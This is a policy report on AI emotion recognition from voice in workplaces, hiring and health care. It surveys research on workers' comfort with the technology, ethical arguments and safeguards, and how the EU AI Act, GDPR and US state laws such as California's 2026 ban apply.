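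The call-centre worker also described another colleague's performance review, which combined emotion data from video with other information. It suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt whether this person was up to the role. Such a result seems hard to disprove, because an employee accused of being unhappy has nothing like sales figures to point to and can only deny it. The employer may give that denial little weight, since it bought the software to avoid relying on what employees say.

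Monitored workers told Roemmich and colleagues that they could not see what the software had recorded or how their employer used it, so they would often not know there was anything to dispute. Staff at the call centre complained to each other only in person, so that the company would not record what they said. The interviews don't show how often employers refuse to correct a score, or whether some have a working appeals process.

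One interviewee, a social worker, preferred employee surveys because she could decide whether to answer and how much to say. Employers want software partly because surveys miss people who hide their problems, but she valued surveys because they let employees keep some feelings to themselves.

### Comfort at work, in hiring and in health care

Roemmich and Andalibi's respondents rated their comfort with each scenario from 0 to 100. The average was 32.5 for uses by employers and about 50 for uses by health care providers, with almost no difference between the representative and minoritised samples. Ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 32 points, so a low average doesn't mean everyone was uncomfortable.

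The workplace average is probably higher than it would be for real monitoring. Every scenario stated that the respondent had consented and that the employer would not normally share the information. Many of the purposes also sounded helpful, such as preventing self-harm. None involved hiring, and only one, assessing work performance, came close to a decision about someone's job.

The employer's purpose made some difference to average comfort at work. The table shows the change from a scenario in which the employer wanted general insights into employees' wellbeing.

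| Purpose of the inference | Representative sample | Minoritised sample |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people at risk of harming others | +6.4 | +7.0 |
| Finding people at risk of harming themselves | +3.2 | +2.6 |
| Inferring mental health for groups only | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| Identifying people who need support | +2.2 | +3.8 |
| Assessing work performance | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Inferring an individual's mental health | −3.5 | −3.7 |

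All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for work performance in the representative sample. Respondents were most comfortable with software that looks for dangerous colleagues, though they might have been less comfortable if the scenarios had mentioned false alarms.

Trust in the employer mattered more than these differences in purpose. In the representative sample, respondents who scored 20 points higher on trusting employers with sensitive information were about 11 points more comfortable, other things being equal. The gap between the most and least acceptable purposes was about 10 points. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a distrusted employer would gain little by describing its monitoring as a wellbeing programme.

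Respondents were also slightly more comfortable with software that analysed speech or text than with software that analysed faces. In the workplace, the difference was 2.7 points in the representative sample and 4.3 in the minoritised one. The paper's introduction states the opposite, but its results are clear. The scenarios grouped speech and text together, so the preference may be mainly for text.

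The newer survey of nearly 600 people does cover hiring. Respondents again found health care the most acceptable of the 11 uses, though their comfort was low even there. The University of Michigan School of Information lists job interviews, social media and consumer research among the uses that caused particular unease. People were somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness and surprise than other emotions.

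Few comparable figures exist for other countries. Bakir, Laffer and McStay (2024) surveyed 2,068 people in the UK but focused on manipulation through emotional AI rather than on employers' use of it.

### Who expects to benefit

Corvite and colleagues found that 32% of the people whose answers they analysed saw no benefit to themselves from emotion AI at work. Others hoped for more support for their wellbeing, a safer or better workplace, or less biased treatment, but they too had concerns. The factory team leader thought software could prevent accidents by detecting fatigue near dangerous machinery. This benefit is plausible, but it would come from detecting fatigue rather than emotion.

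Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues studied the same survey's open-ended answers about mental health care, where supporters of emotion inference hope it will improve diagnosis and treatment. But Roemmich and Andalibi report that patients worried about losing autonomy, access to care and a good relationship with their provider.

Comfort with emotion inference varies among minoritised groups and is not always lower than among other people. The University of Michigan School of Information reports lower comfort among marginalised groups, but it also reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except with its use in public spaces and job interviews. In Roemmich and Andalibi's minoritised sample, Black respondents were about 7 points more comfortable than white respondents with emotion inference at work, while Asian respondents were about 8 points less comfortable.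 Trans and non-binary respondents were about 15 points less comfortable than men with its use in health care. With so many comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The 14 job seekers appreciated only the convenience of doing the interview remotely and at a time that suited them, which does not require emotion inference. Even this convenience may not appeal to most applicants, since most of the people Avery and colleagues invited to a recorded interview did not complete it. A study of people who have taken a recorded interview would not include those who dropped out at that stage.

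Some workers hope that emotion inference will protect them from prejudice, but managers may expect other benefits. An audit manager told Roemmich and colleagues that emotion data could help an employer "build a case" against someone it wanted to dismiss, and recalled a woman whom her organisation had dismissed without cause. The manager thought the software would be especially useful for detecting women's "extreme" emotions at work, and so would have used it to support her own prejudice.

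## The arguments for use, for limits and for a ban

Workers and job applicants worry that software will misread their feelings, that it will read them correctly, and that they cannot refuse its use. Researchers and campaigners share many of these worries, and their proposals range from checklists for developers to a complete ban.

### What researchers and campaigners propose

In 2019, the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, called on regulators to ban "affect recognition" in important decisions about people's lives. Its *2019 AI Now Report* gives the examples of hiring, setting insurance prices, and assessing patients' pain or students' performance at school. AI Now defined affect recognition as a kind of facial recognition, but its co-founder Kate Crawford included tone of voice when she explained the term in a news report republished by Courteville Group. According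 to Reuters' *Researchers criticise AI software that predicts emotions*, the ban was AI Now's top priority partly because there was still time to stop widespread adoption.

In a joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2021) recommended prohibiting all emotion inference except for specified uses, mainly in health and research, with safeguards. AI Now had instead listed the uses to forbid. Its proposal would allow a game that adapts to the player's mood, which the EU bodies would ban, but would forbid software that assesses a patient's pain, which they might allow. The EDPB and EDPS also wanted to ban automated recognition of human features, including voices, in publicly accessible spaces, which would probably cover an aggression detector in a railway station.

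In late 2024, the Dutch data protection authority asked for comments on the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) calls for a ban in all contexts and opposes exceptions for medical and safety uses. Amnesty International's *Oproep tot input AI-systemen voor emotieherkenning op de werkplek* (2024), a joint letter with several other groups, asks for a ban wherever human rights are at stake, including migration, border control and policing. Both rely heavily on research about faces, so their evidence on voices is weaker than their wording suggests.

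Other researchers set conditions instead. In *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems*, Stark and Hoey (2019) require that a system's concepts, data, norms and aims align. Suppose a bank wants to know how customers feel about its service but uses software trained on actors performing anger. The system fails the condition, however accurate the software is on actors, because it was trained on performed emotion and the bank wants to detect felt emotion.

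Mohammad lists 50 considerations, such as who benefits from automation and whether it shifts power, and deliberately leaves open whether anyone should build these systems. In *Ethical Awareness in Paralinguistics* (2022), Batliner, Neumann and colleagues classify voice applications by features such as whether they are intrusive, monitor people or process speech on the user's own device. They also ask how directly the data represent what the deployer wants to know. For a lender, a borrower's own credit history is more direct evidence than the neighbourhood's. By the same test, an applicant's record of handling complaints is better evidence than the applicant's tone. Their list, which they compare to a packing list, doesn't settle whether an application should be used.

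*Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* comes closest to offering practical rules. Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, a mostly Microsoft team that included Picard, wrote 12 guidelines on communication, consent, calibration and what to do when systems fail. One is that people should be able to decline without losing access to important opportunities. Read strictly, this would rule out emotion scoring in most hiring, and they acknowledge that automated selection of candidates cannot easily satisfy it. But they add that some guidelines may not apply in every context, which employers could use to justify an exception.

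### Arguments against use

Organisations should base serious decisions about people only on measurements that work. There is no good evidence that voice scores measure what people feel, so organisations should not use them for these decisions. EPIC goes further and calls emotion recognition "categorically flawed".

The best reply is that the evidence deployers need depends on what they claim. Claims that a speaker is agitated, for instance, are better supported than claims that a speaker is angry. Mohammad compares emotion recognition to machine translation, which can be useful even though the machine does not understand language. This reply defeats the argument as a case for banning every use, but it doesn't justify an employer rejecting applicants as hostile based on their voices.

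Modest claims can also let vendors avoid regulation. EPIC points to Retorio, which says that its coaching software only checks facial expressions and that the EU's AI Act therefore does not apply. Yet the software suggests what emotions other people might see in those expressions. Regulators would have to examine how deployers use the output as well as how vendors describe it.

The privacy argument is that people have a right to decide who knows what they feel, so a system that reveals their feelings to others without asking wrongs them even when it is accurate. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) traces this idea to the legal scholars Warren and Brandeis, whose 1890 article on the right to privacy mentions emotions 12 times.

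A defender can reply that everyone within earshot can hear feelings in a voice, and that a colleague who notices a shaky voice has done nothing wrong. But the colleague will probably forget it within a week, while an employer's software can keep a searchable record of every shaky sentence for years. The speaker also knows which colleagues are in the room. The defender's argument justifies noticing an obvious display of emotion at the time, but does little to justify keeping a record or looking for feelings the speaker is trying to hide.

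Consent can justify an intrusion on privacy only if refusing is a real option, and for many applicants and employees refusing could mean losing the job. Their consent therefore justifies very little. Defenders of emotion scoring can point out that employers impose some conditions without free consent, such as alcohol tests for pilots. But the case for those tests rests on evidence that they work and that drunk pilots are dangerous. An employer needs an equally strong justification for emotion scoring, although unequal power alone doesn't prove that the practice is wrong.

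Scoring can also make power more unequal. EPIC warns that an employer could use dissatisfaction scores to identify and dismiss workers engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising, and cite the score as the reason.

People should also be able to challenge evidence that an organisation uses against them. An employee who is scored as resentful can only deny it, so on this argument emotion scores should never count as evidence against anyone.

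One reply is to let the speaker's own account prevail. Hernandez and colleagues recommend letting people review and remove measurements of their emotions. This works when the speaker has no reason to lie, but almost anyone accused of resentment in a disciplinary hearing would deny it. The employer would then have to ignore the denials or discard the scores. Another reply is that a manager's hunch about resentment is just as hard to disprove. That is partly true, but the employee can at least ask the manager what gave that impression, and colleagues may know that the manager takes offence easily.

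The last argument is that organisations should not gather emotion data at all, because they often find new uses for data they already hold, and people cannot agree to uses nobody has thought of yet. EPIC gives the example of schools that monitored students' searches, supposedly to prevent self-harm or find searches for sexual material. The schools tracked searches about sexual orientation and gender identity, and outed students to their parents. That case did not involve voices, but Taipei's hotline recordings spread to new uses in a similar way.

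The argument that the data could spread applies to nearly all personal data, and the usual remedy is to limit access and delete the data early. A system that analyses a call live and stores nothing leaves little data that could spread. The argument therefore supports strict deletion rules more than a ban, unless there is good reason to think deployers will ignore them.

### Arguments for use

Human assessors also judge tone, but inconsistently, while software applies the same criteria to everyone. If consistent judgement is fairer, employers should be free to use software. HireVue spokeswoman Kim Paone made a similar argument in 2019, saying the company's technology had helped "remove the very significant human bias" in hiring, according to Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*.

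But consistency is fairer only if the criterion is relevant, and a consistent error can hurt the same person at several employers. Suppose interviewers at ten employers each have a 30% chance of mistaking an applicant's flat voice for indifference. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten make this mistake is about 6 in a million. If all ten employers use the same software and it makes the mistake, the applicant fails all ten times. Employers can also get consistency without judging tone, as Avery and colleagues' experiment with transcripts showed.

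The strongest argument for use is that it could protect life and health. Software may notice distress that people miss, early enough to save lives, so a total ban could lead to deaths. In an article republished by the South African site Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder gives the examples of detecting warning signs of youth suicide and identifying drunk drivers. Latif and colleagues expect emotion recognition to help reduce suicide, but they also warn that a small, deliberate change to the input could cause a false diagnosis.

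Whether software notices distress that people miss has to be tested, and even a correct alarm helps only if someone acts on it in time. Some of these aims can also be met without emotion recognition. EPIC notes that limits on driving time, compulsory breaks and sensors that detect swerving already address tired drivers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that car software report "closed eyes" instead of "drowsiness", since closed eyes are easier to check. Still, if a careful trial showed that a voice system saved lives, it is hard to see why EPIC's objections should outweigh that result. The argument supports exceptions for uses that have passed such a trial.

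Some defenders of the technology stress that accuracy can improve, so a permanent ban based on errors could outlast its justification. Systems are getting better at predicting what emotion listeners hear in a voice, but this is different from knowing what the speaker feels. Greater accuracy may also require more intrusion. *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023), a review of 43 works that focuses on faces, cites a warning that adding context to improve recognition could lead to more invasive data collection. A law can allow for progress by permitting a use once the evidence supports it. Vendors would have to wait until then, but a permissive law would expose applicants to harm from errors in the meantime.

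A broad ban might also deter hospitals, universities and funders from the research on emotional speech needed to find out what works. In the report republished by Courteville Group, the founder of a British company developing emotion technology backed AI Now's call but did not want restrictions to hamper all work in the area. A ban only on using scores in decisions would leave researchers free to work with volunteers, which is a good answer to this concern for most research. However, volunteers in a practice interview have less at stake than real applicants and may sound different.

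### Error or intrusion

Taken together, the measurement and privacy arguments imply that more accurate software only replaces one wrong with another, because it exposes the feelings of people it would otherwise have misjudged. Suppose an employer secretly scores 100 employees and the software is right about 70. The employer then knows something private about 70 people and believes something false about 30. If better software is right about 95, the employer holds 25 fewer false beliefs but has exposed the feelings of 25 more people.

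Some uses of emotion inference from voice avoid both the objection that errors do harm and the objection that accurate inferences are intrusive. Errors do little harm if they have only minor consequences for the speaker, or if the speaker can correct them before anyone acts. Accurate inferences are not intrusive if the speaker wants the recipient to know how they feel. A use has to meet both conditions.

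Most job applicants don't want the employer to know how nervous they are, and they can be rejected because of an error they never learn about. Hernandez and colleagues suggest using emotion recognition to help interviewers conduct better interviews instead of selecting candidates. For instance, an interviewer might slow down after a prompt that the applicant sounds tense. But the interviewer usually helps to decide who gets the job, so the prompt could still influence the decision. A practice tool that applicants use alone at home would avoid both problems, provided no employer receives the results.

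Someone who calls an ambulance, by contrast, usually wants the call handler to know how frightened they are. Errors are the main problem here. Software that may move distressed callers up the queue but never down can still be unsafe, because moving one caller up moves others down. If two frightened callers jump ahead of someone calmly reporting chest pains, and the only free handler spends three minutes on each, the calm caller waits six minutes longer.

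An alert to a handler who is already on the line would be safer. If a caller insists that everything is fine but sounds terrified, the handler could ask a yes-or-no question in case someone else is listening. If the software is wrong, the question wastes a few seconds. But the handler must not treat the lack of an alert as a sign that the caller is safe. Using the score later in a criminal investigation would again be intrusive.

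A therapy aid that the patient chooses comes closest to avoiding the dilemma. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might use an app that compares their voice each day with a baseline from their own earlier recordings and shows the result only to them. They can disagree with the result or delete the app.

Even so, an app that reports a calm voice might persuade someone in danger not to seek help, and Hernandez and colleagues warn that people may rely on such apps instead of a trained counsellor. Katirai describes a "smart" mirror intended to help autistic children with emotions. In an early trial, health professionals worried that such technology covers too few emotions and that children might find the mirror uncomfortable. The patient must also remain free to stop. If an insurer offers a discount for sharing the scores, a patient who needs the money has little more freedom to stop than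 an employee does.

### Safeguards short of a ban

Most uses do not avoid the dilemma as fully as a private therapy aid does, so whether they are acceptable depends largely on how well safeguards work. The table shows how far five common safeguards address the five objections.

| Safeguard | Invalid measurement | Loss of privacy | Unequal power | No way to contest a score | Spread to other uses |
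|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in consent | No | Yes, if refusing costs nothing | No | No | Partly |
| Human review | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Validation in the setting of use | Yes, for the claim tested | No | No | Partly | No |
| Declining to predict when unsure | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Privacy techniques | No | Mostly against outsiders | Rarely | No | Partly |

Hernandez and colleagues propose a good test of consent, which is that people should be able to explain in their own words what they are agreeing to. They also want bystanders to consent. These conditions are realistic for a patient choosing an app, but less so at work, where refusing may itself attract attention. If 95 of 100 employees agree, a manager may wonder what the other five are hiding. Consent to a named purpose can limit how far the data spreads, but it does not make the measurement valid.

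Human reviewers can catch errors that have a checkable answer, such as whether a caller made a threat. It is much harder to check whether an applicant was anxious, because the reviewer hears only the voice that the software analysed. Reviewers may also defer to the software, a tendency known as automation bias. Hernandez and colleagues say that reviewers need enough time, support and awareness of the situation, and should be personally accountable for the outcome. Recording their own judgement before seeing the score would also help. None of this protects privacy, and review may reduce it, because another person listens to the recording.

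Validating the software where it will be used responds most directly to the measurement objection, and people can cite a known error rate when they dispute a score. But thorough validation can require a large collection of sensitive data, more than a deployer might expect. Suppose 2% of a helpline's callers are in distress. A test on 1,000 calls will include about 20 from distressed callers. If the software finds 16 of them, its recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If a tenth of callers have a particular accent, the test will include only about two distressed callers with that accent. To include 100 such callers, the helpline would need about 50,000 calls, along with reliable information about how the callers felt.

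A system can also decline to predict when it is unsure. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, tested this on software that forecasts, mostly from text, whether a speaker's emotion is about to change. They used conversations with known outcomes to set a confidence threshold below which the software makes no prediction. The threshold was meant to keep the average error rate per conversation within a chosen limit, and it did so in all 12 configurations they tested.

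The software achieved this largely by raising fewer alarms. On a collection of everyday dialogues, one model originally detected 65.6% of emotional changes. When Wen and colleagues set the error target for its alarms at 10%, it detected only 6.2%, and with a target of 30% it detected 26.2%.

The average error rate can also be low when many predictions are wrong, because a conversation without any predictions counts as having no errors. If a system makes no predictions in 86 of 100 conversations and gets half its predictions wrong in each of the other 14, its average error rate is only 7%. When Wen and colleagues tested the model on television dialogue with a target of 10%, the average error rate was about 8%, but it was 57% in conversations where the model made any predictions.

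If a system can withhold predictions, a deployer should ask how often it is wrong when it does make one. Withholding a result doesn't protect privacy, since the software must analyse the voice first. In hiring, a recruiter might also hold a missing score against the applicant.

Privacy techniques for emotion recognition mostly protect recordings. Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 that proposed technical solutions to privacy problems in the field. Thirty-nine described the input data, such as speech or images of faces, as sensitive, but only six considered the nature of the emotion inferences. Nineteen used federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices so that the raw recordings never go to a central server. Other papers added noise to the data or trained models to ignore a speaker's identity, age or gender.

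Methods such as encrypting recordings and keeping them on the employee's own laptop can protect the employee from hackers, but they don't stop a manager who is supposed to receive the emotion scores from learning who is unhappy. Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that purely technical solutions may not be a realistic goal, and suggest that researchers could refuse to design emotion recognition at all.

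Two of the 62 papers were about preventing emotion inference itself. In one, Testa and colleagues added noise to speech so that emotion recognition would fail. Someone calling a bank could in principle use such a filter without the bank's permission, and so have some control over what the bank can infer. But vendors could train their systems on filtered speech, and an employer could forbid its staff to use the filter.

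## What laws and company rules allow and forbid

Employees in the European Union should not need such a filter, because the law there forbids most employers from inferring emotions from their voices. Few other places go that far. Elsewhere, the law mostly regulates how organisations collect voice data and prohibits discriminatory decisions, and an employer that meets those conditions may score emotions.

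### The EU's rules, step by step

The EU's AI Act applies to both companies that sell AI systems and organisations that use them. Applying it to a voice product involves answering up to five questions.

1. **Does it infer emotions or intentions from biometric data?** Only then is it an "emotion recognition system". Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which include the voice.
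2. **Does it do so at work or in education?** Article 5(1)(f) bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions there. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.
3. **Is the purpose medical or safety-related?** If so, the ban does not apply.
4. **If the ban does not apply, is the system high-risk?** The Act generally puts emotion recognition in this class. The provider must then manage risks, check the training data, document accuracy and make human oversight possible.
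5. **Do the people concerned know?** The deployer must tell them that the system is operating, except in some legally authorised crime detection.

The duties for high-risk systems could improve testing. But a provider might meet the accuracy requirement by reporting how well its labels match listeners' labels, which would not show whether the system correctly identifies what a bank's customers feel.

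In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission gives several examples involving voices and interprets "workplace" broadly. The term covers shops, cars and video calls, and the prohibition protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also protects job applicants, because the imbalance of power starts at recruitment. An employer therefore may not score an applicant's tone for nervousness, or monitor the emotional tone of a hybrid team meeting, even to prevent conflict.

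In education, the ban covers schools, universities and vocational training, including admissions. People may choose to use a language app that infers emotions, but a school may not require its students to use one.

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding, and the Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

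### Medical and safety exceptions

The Commission wants regulators to read the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with the CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU requirements. Software that helps an employee with autism understand colleagues' emotions could qualify, but software that checks staff for burnout or depression does not, nor does general monitoring of wellbeing.

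"Safety" covers life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer could perhaps measure anxiety in someone who works with dangerous chemicals, but could not use the result to assess their performance. The Commission also expects the employer to check whether a less intrusive method would work, and to limit how long it uses the system and on whom. The Commission suggests a written expert opinion as one safeguard.

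The Commission's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring from a student's voice that the student is furious and about to become violent. A school would therefore need the safety exception to use an aggression detector. Preventing an assault is a safety purpose, but it is hard to call a device necessary if it reacts to coughs and misses screams, as the ones ProPublica tested did.

The ban applies only in work and education. According to the Commission, it does not cover software that analyses emergency calls or systems that measure the general noise and mood of a crowd without inferring any individual's emotions.

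### Disputed edges of the ban

A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the European Commission accepts using it to track customers' anger or impatience, for example to help employees cope. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* interprets this as allowed only if the software does not track employees' emotions at the same time. The Commission's February 2025 text attaches that condition to a similar example about cameras used to detect suspicious customers, but not to the voice example.

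The Commission is more lenient when a system cannot avoid capturing staff, as with security guards near an aggression detector in a stadium. The deployer must take precautions and make sure employees face no adverse consequences. A call centre would find it harder to make this argument, since it can often record each side of a call separately and analyse only the customer's.

Customers' emotion scores can also affect employees. A manager could rank staff by how many of their callers sounded angry, much as Budapest Bank used its call analysis to rate call handlers. Even if an employee lost a bonus because of the scores, the ban probably would not apply, because the software would infer only customers' emotions. But systems that evaluate workers count as high-risk under the Act.

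The Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach the personnel department and cannot influence assessment or promotion. This is close to the private practice tool discussed earlier. But in many call centres, the supervisor who coaches an employee also writes the performance review, so a poor score could influence the review. An employer that relies on this permission would do better to show the results only to the employee.

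**Transcripts and tone.** The Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as covering only inferences from biometric data, which the article does not mention. It takes this condition from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, and concludes that the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, such as with software that analyses the tone of an article. The Commission does not discuss transcripts of speech, but by the same reasoning an employer would be allowed to infer frustration from a transcript of an employee's words, though not from the sound of the employee's voice.

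This distinction is hard to check when a company uses a speech language model. The model receives the recording itself, so telling it to judge only the words does not guarantee that tone has no effect. An employer that wants to stay within the rules could transcribe the call first and give the model only the text.

**Intentions and attitudes.** The Act's definition covers emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission reads the ban as covering intentions too, so it would apply to software that predicts from employees' voices which of them intend to resign. A vendor could argue in court that the Act's wording does not support this reading. The Commission also says that calling the result an "attitude" does not avoid the ban, so selling a tone-based score for hostility or enthusiasm is risky.

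Detecting a raised voice or a whisper is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A dashboard could therefore show that an employee spoke 30% louder than usual and leave the manager to conclude that the employee was angry. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this if the vendor advertised the dashboard as a way to find angry staff.

**Stress and fatigue.** The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, so a system that warns a tired driver is not emotion recognition. *Forbudt brug af AI*, from Denmark's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), likewise separates tiredness and pain from feelings such as joy, grief and embarrassment. Stress is both physical and emotional, and the Commission says that employers may not carry out general monitoring of it, even for health reasons. A vendor that renamed a stress score "fatigue" would need evidence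 that its software could distinguish the two, because both can change the same features of a voice.

### One call under the EU rules

Suppose a customer phones a bank about a wrong charge and shouts. The tired employee raises their voice once, then apologises. The table applies the Act, as the Commission reads it, to different ways the bank could use the recording.

| Use of the recording | Result under the AI Act |
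|---|---|
| Detect anger in the customer's tone to support the employee | Allowed, but the bank must tell the customer; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Score the employee's tone for a performance review | Banned |
| Score the employee's tone for private coaching | Allowed if it cannot affect the job; the employee must know |
| Rate the employee's friendliness from the transcript | Probably outside the ban; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
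| Rate the employee by how angry customers sound | Probably outside the ban; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Report that the employee's voice rose | Outside the ban unless used to infer emotion |
| Estimate the employee's stress for a wellbeing report | Banned |

The employee's apology could therefore count against them if software judged it insincere from the words, but not from the sound of their voice. This distinction is hard to defend on privacy grounds, since the employee might object equally to both kinds of analysis. It makes more sense as a rule about evidence, because the employee can at least reread the transcript and dispute what the words meant.

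### The position in December 2026

The ban is in force, but the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that an amending regulation published on 24 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and employment systems, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Cooley gives a later date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

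The delay may last longer for some products. According to Cooley, if a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A vendor of customer-emotion software therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027.

The duty to tell people about emotion recognition took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. A bank that scores callers' tone must now tell them. A notice that mentions only "quality assurance", like Budapest Bank's, would not be enough.

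Enforcement of the ban has barely begun. In a review of the Act's lists, the European Commission noted that the rules for enforcing its bans would apply only from 2 August 2026, 18 months after the bans took effect. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement. In September, Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced its first completed inspections in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* ("First inspection of prohibited AI practice completed", 2026). No authority appears to have fined anyone under the Act for inferring emotions from voices.

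Pingen (2025) puts the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover. For large companies the higher amount applies, so the limit is 7% once turnover exceeds €500 million. Such fines are a serious threat to a vendor if regulators impose them. In April 2026, UC Today described dashboards that use call-centre agents' voices to choose emoji faces shown next to their names, which is almost exactly what the ban covers.

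The guidelines on banned practices date from February 2025, and the Bundesnetzagentur notes that they have been available in all EU languages since July 2025. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board were also preparing joint guidelines, due in 2026, on how the AI Act and data protection law interact.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects customers as well as workers and applies whether software analyses tone or text. An organisation needs a legal basis for using someone's recording, must explain what the recording is used for, and must assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. People can object if the legal basis is the organisation's own interests.

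The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the data must allow or confirm the unique identification of a person, and they get special protection only when an organisation uses them for that purpose. A bank might measure a caller's pitch to detect anger and to check that the caller is the account holder. Both uses involve biometric data under the AI Act, but only the identity check clearly gets special protection under the GDPR. An anger score is usually ordinary personal data, but a score that reveals depression would probably count as health data, which also has special protection.

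The Court of Justice's later SCHUFA ruling (2023), about a German credit agency, supports the Hungarian authority's concern in the Budapest Bank case about rankings that guide employees. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding about a contract. An interview score that determines which applicants a recruiter looks at could raise the same issue.

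National employment law can go further. Italy's data protection authority warned Myndoor, whose software analyses the text of workplace chat messages rather than voices, that giving employers its stress reports would probably break the law (PPC Land, 2026). The authority reached this conclusion even though employees choose whether to activate the software and employers can see only an average for the whole workforce, calculated when at least ten people use it.

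Its main reason was that Italian law forbids employers to collect information irrelevant to a person's work, and the authority considers an employee's emotional state irrelevant. This rule applies to tone, text and a manager's questions, so it covers the transcript analysis that the AI Act probably doesn't cover. The rule applies even if the software is accurate.

The authority also cited the AI Act's emotion ban, although the Commission would exclude a system that analyses only text from that ban. The warning does not settle this disagreement, because the authority had other grounds and imposed no fine. Only one company had received a report, and the authority had no evidence that the company could identify anyone from it.

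### The United States

No US federal law specifically regulates emotion recognition. Employers face a mixture of state, local and older federal rules, most of which don't address whether the software works.

| Rule | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020 | Employers must explain AI analysis of video interviews beforehand and get consent | Phone interviews, existing staff, customers |
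| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, 2008 | Companies need a written release to collect a voiceprint | Probably scores from software that cannot identify the speaker |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from 2026 | Employers must disclose AI use in employment decisions and avoid discriminatory effects | Software that is equally wrong about every group |
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since 2023 | Employers need a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and must notify candidates | Disability, and whether the score predicts anything |
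| Employee Polygraph Protection Act, 1988 (federal) | Most private employers may not use voice stress analysers to judge honesty | Emotion scores not used to judge honesty |

The Illinois video interview law gives applicants information they would otherwise rarely get, but it relies on consent. An employer may not use AI to evaluate applicants who refuse, but the law does not require the employer to offer them another kind of interview.

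The state's biometric law has stronger enforcement because individuals can sue. It lists "voiceprint" without defining it. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal court let a customer proceed with a claim that an automated drive-through system extracted vocal features such as pitch and volume, as emotion software also does. The court did not decide whether the system really collected voiceprints, and an emotion vendor could argue that its measurements cannot identify anyone. The two EU definitions differ in a similar way.

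New York City's audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or gives them high scores. As the earlier hiring example showed, a tool can select groups at equal rates and still wrongly reject more people from one group, so even the best possible audit result doesn't show that a tool treats groups equally.

California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, warn that software analysing an applicant's tone of voice may discriminate, including against people with disabilities, and that the employer may need to provide an accommodation. California also requires written consent before anyone other than the police uses voice stress patterns to determine whether a person is telling the truth. Unlike the federal polygraph law, this requirement protects customers, such as someone phoning an insurer about a stolen car.

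A tool may fall under lie detector laws even if it is called something else. In *Baker v. CVS Health* (2024), an applicant argued that CVS had used HireVue's video interviews to judge honesty without giving the lie detector notice that Massachusetts requires. A federal judge refused to dismiss the claim but did not rule that the interview was a lie detector.

The most direct US restriction is a new California law. It bans employers from using AI to predict workers' emotional states from their biometric data, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so employers probably have until then to comply.

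The description matches Assembly Bill 1883, which was awaiting signature when Santiago (2026) summarised it in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*. The bill applies to private companies, public employers and labour contractors. It covers any device or software that collects employees' data or communications other than by direct observation. Santiago does not mention a requirement that the data be biometric. If the final law has none, it could also cover transcripts, which the EU ban does not cover as the Commission interprets it.

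Santiago reports only one exemption, for certain aircraft, space, defence and security work under federal rules or contracts. The law has no equivalent of the EU's permission for private coaching. But both accounts refer to workers or employees, so it is unclear whether the law protects applicants. It does not protect customers.

The penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. Civil penalties are at most $500 per violation, although courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. If a court counted one violation for each of 200 monitored employees, the civil penalty would be at most $100,000.

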